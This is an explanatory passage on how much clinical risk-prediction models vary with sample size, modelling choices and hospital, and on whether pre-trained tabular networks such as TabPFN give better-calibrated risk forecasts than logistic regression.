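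When only the sample varied, 95% of the predictions for a typical patient fell within a range of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. At a treatment threshold of 10%, the share of models that disagreed with the majority about a patient fell from 6% to 1%. When the method, measurements and hospital also varied, this share was 12% with 400 patients and 11% with 10,000, and the range of predictions with 10,000 patients was still 39 points.

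Not all of this range is error. Patients with the same features may really have different risks in different hospitals, and some of the 594 ways of building a model are probably worse than others. Disagreement between models also doesn't always mean much regret, because a patient whose true risk is close to 10% loses little from either decision. Barreñada and colleagues found that the models were useful for the population as a whole and argue that this is enough to justify using one. But their results show that a narrow confidence interval around one model's prediction can greatly understate how much the prediction depends on the researchers' choices.

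### Pre-trained networks

Pre-trained networks such as TabPFN, which did well at estimating whole distributions, may reduce the bias from a wrong formula with less data than earlier flexible methods needed. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* reports Brier scores of 0.124 for TabPFN and 0.134 for logistic regression on one hospital dataset. Randomness in the outcomes adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference of 0.010 is how much lower TabPFN's mean squared error was, measured against the true risks. Apart from chance variation in the test data, the root-mean-square error of logistic regression was therefore at least √0.010, or 10 percentage points.

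*Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of acute kidney injury, measured net benefit directly. TabPFN had a higher net benefit than the other models, and than treating everyone or nobody, over a wide range of thresholds. But comparisons on real patients cannot show how far TabPFN's forecasts are from the true risks.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses simulated patients, whose true risks are known, to test how many patients a pre-trained network needs before its forecasts are calibrated. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and compared three such networks (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with several forms of logistic regression. They concluded that the networks are not a shortcut to calibrated predictions. This is compatible with the good results on hospital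 data, because a network can score better than its rivals and still need a large sample to be calibrated.
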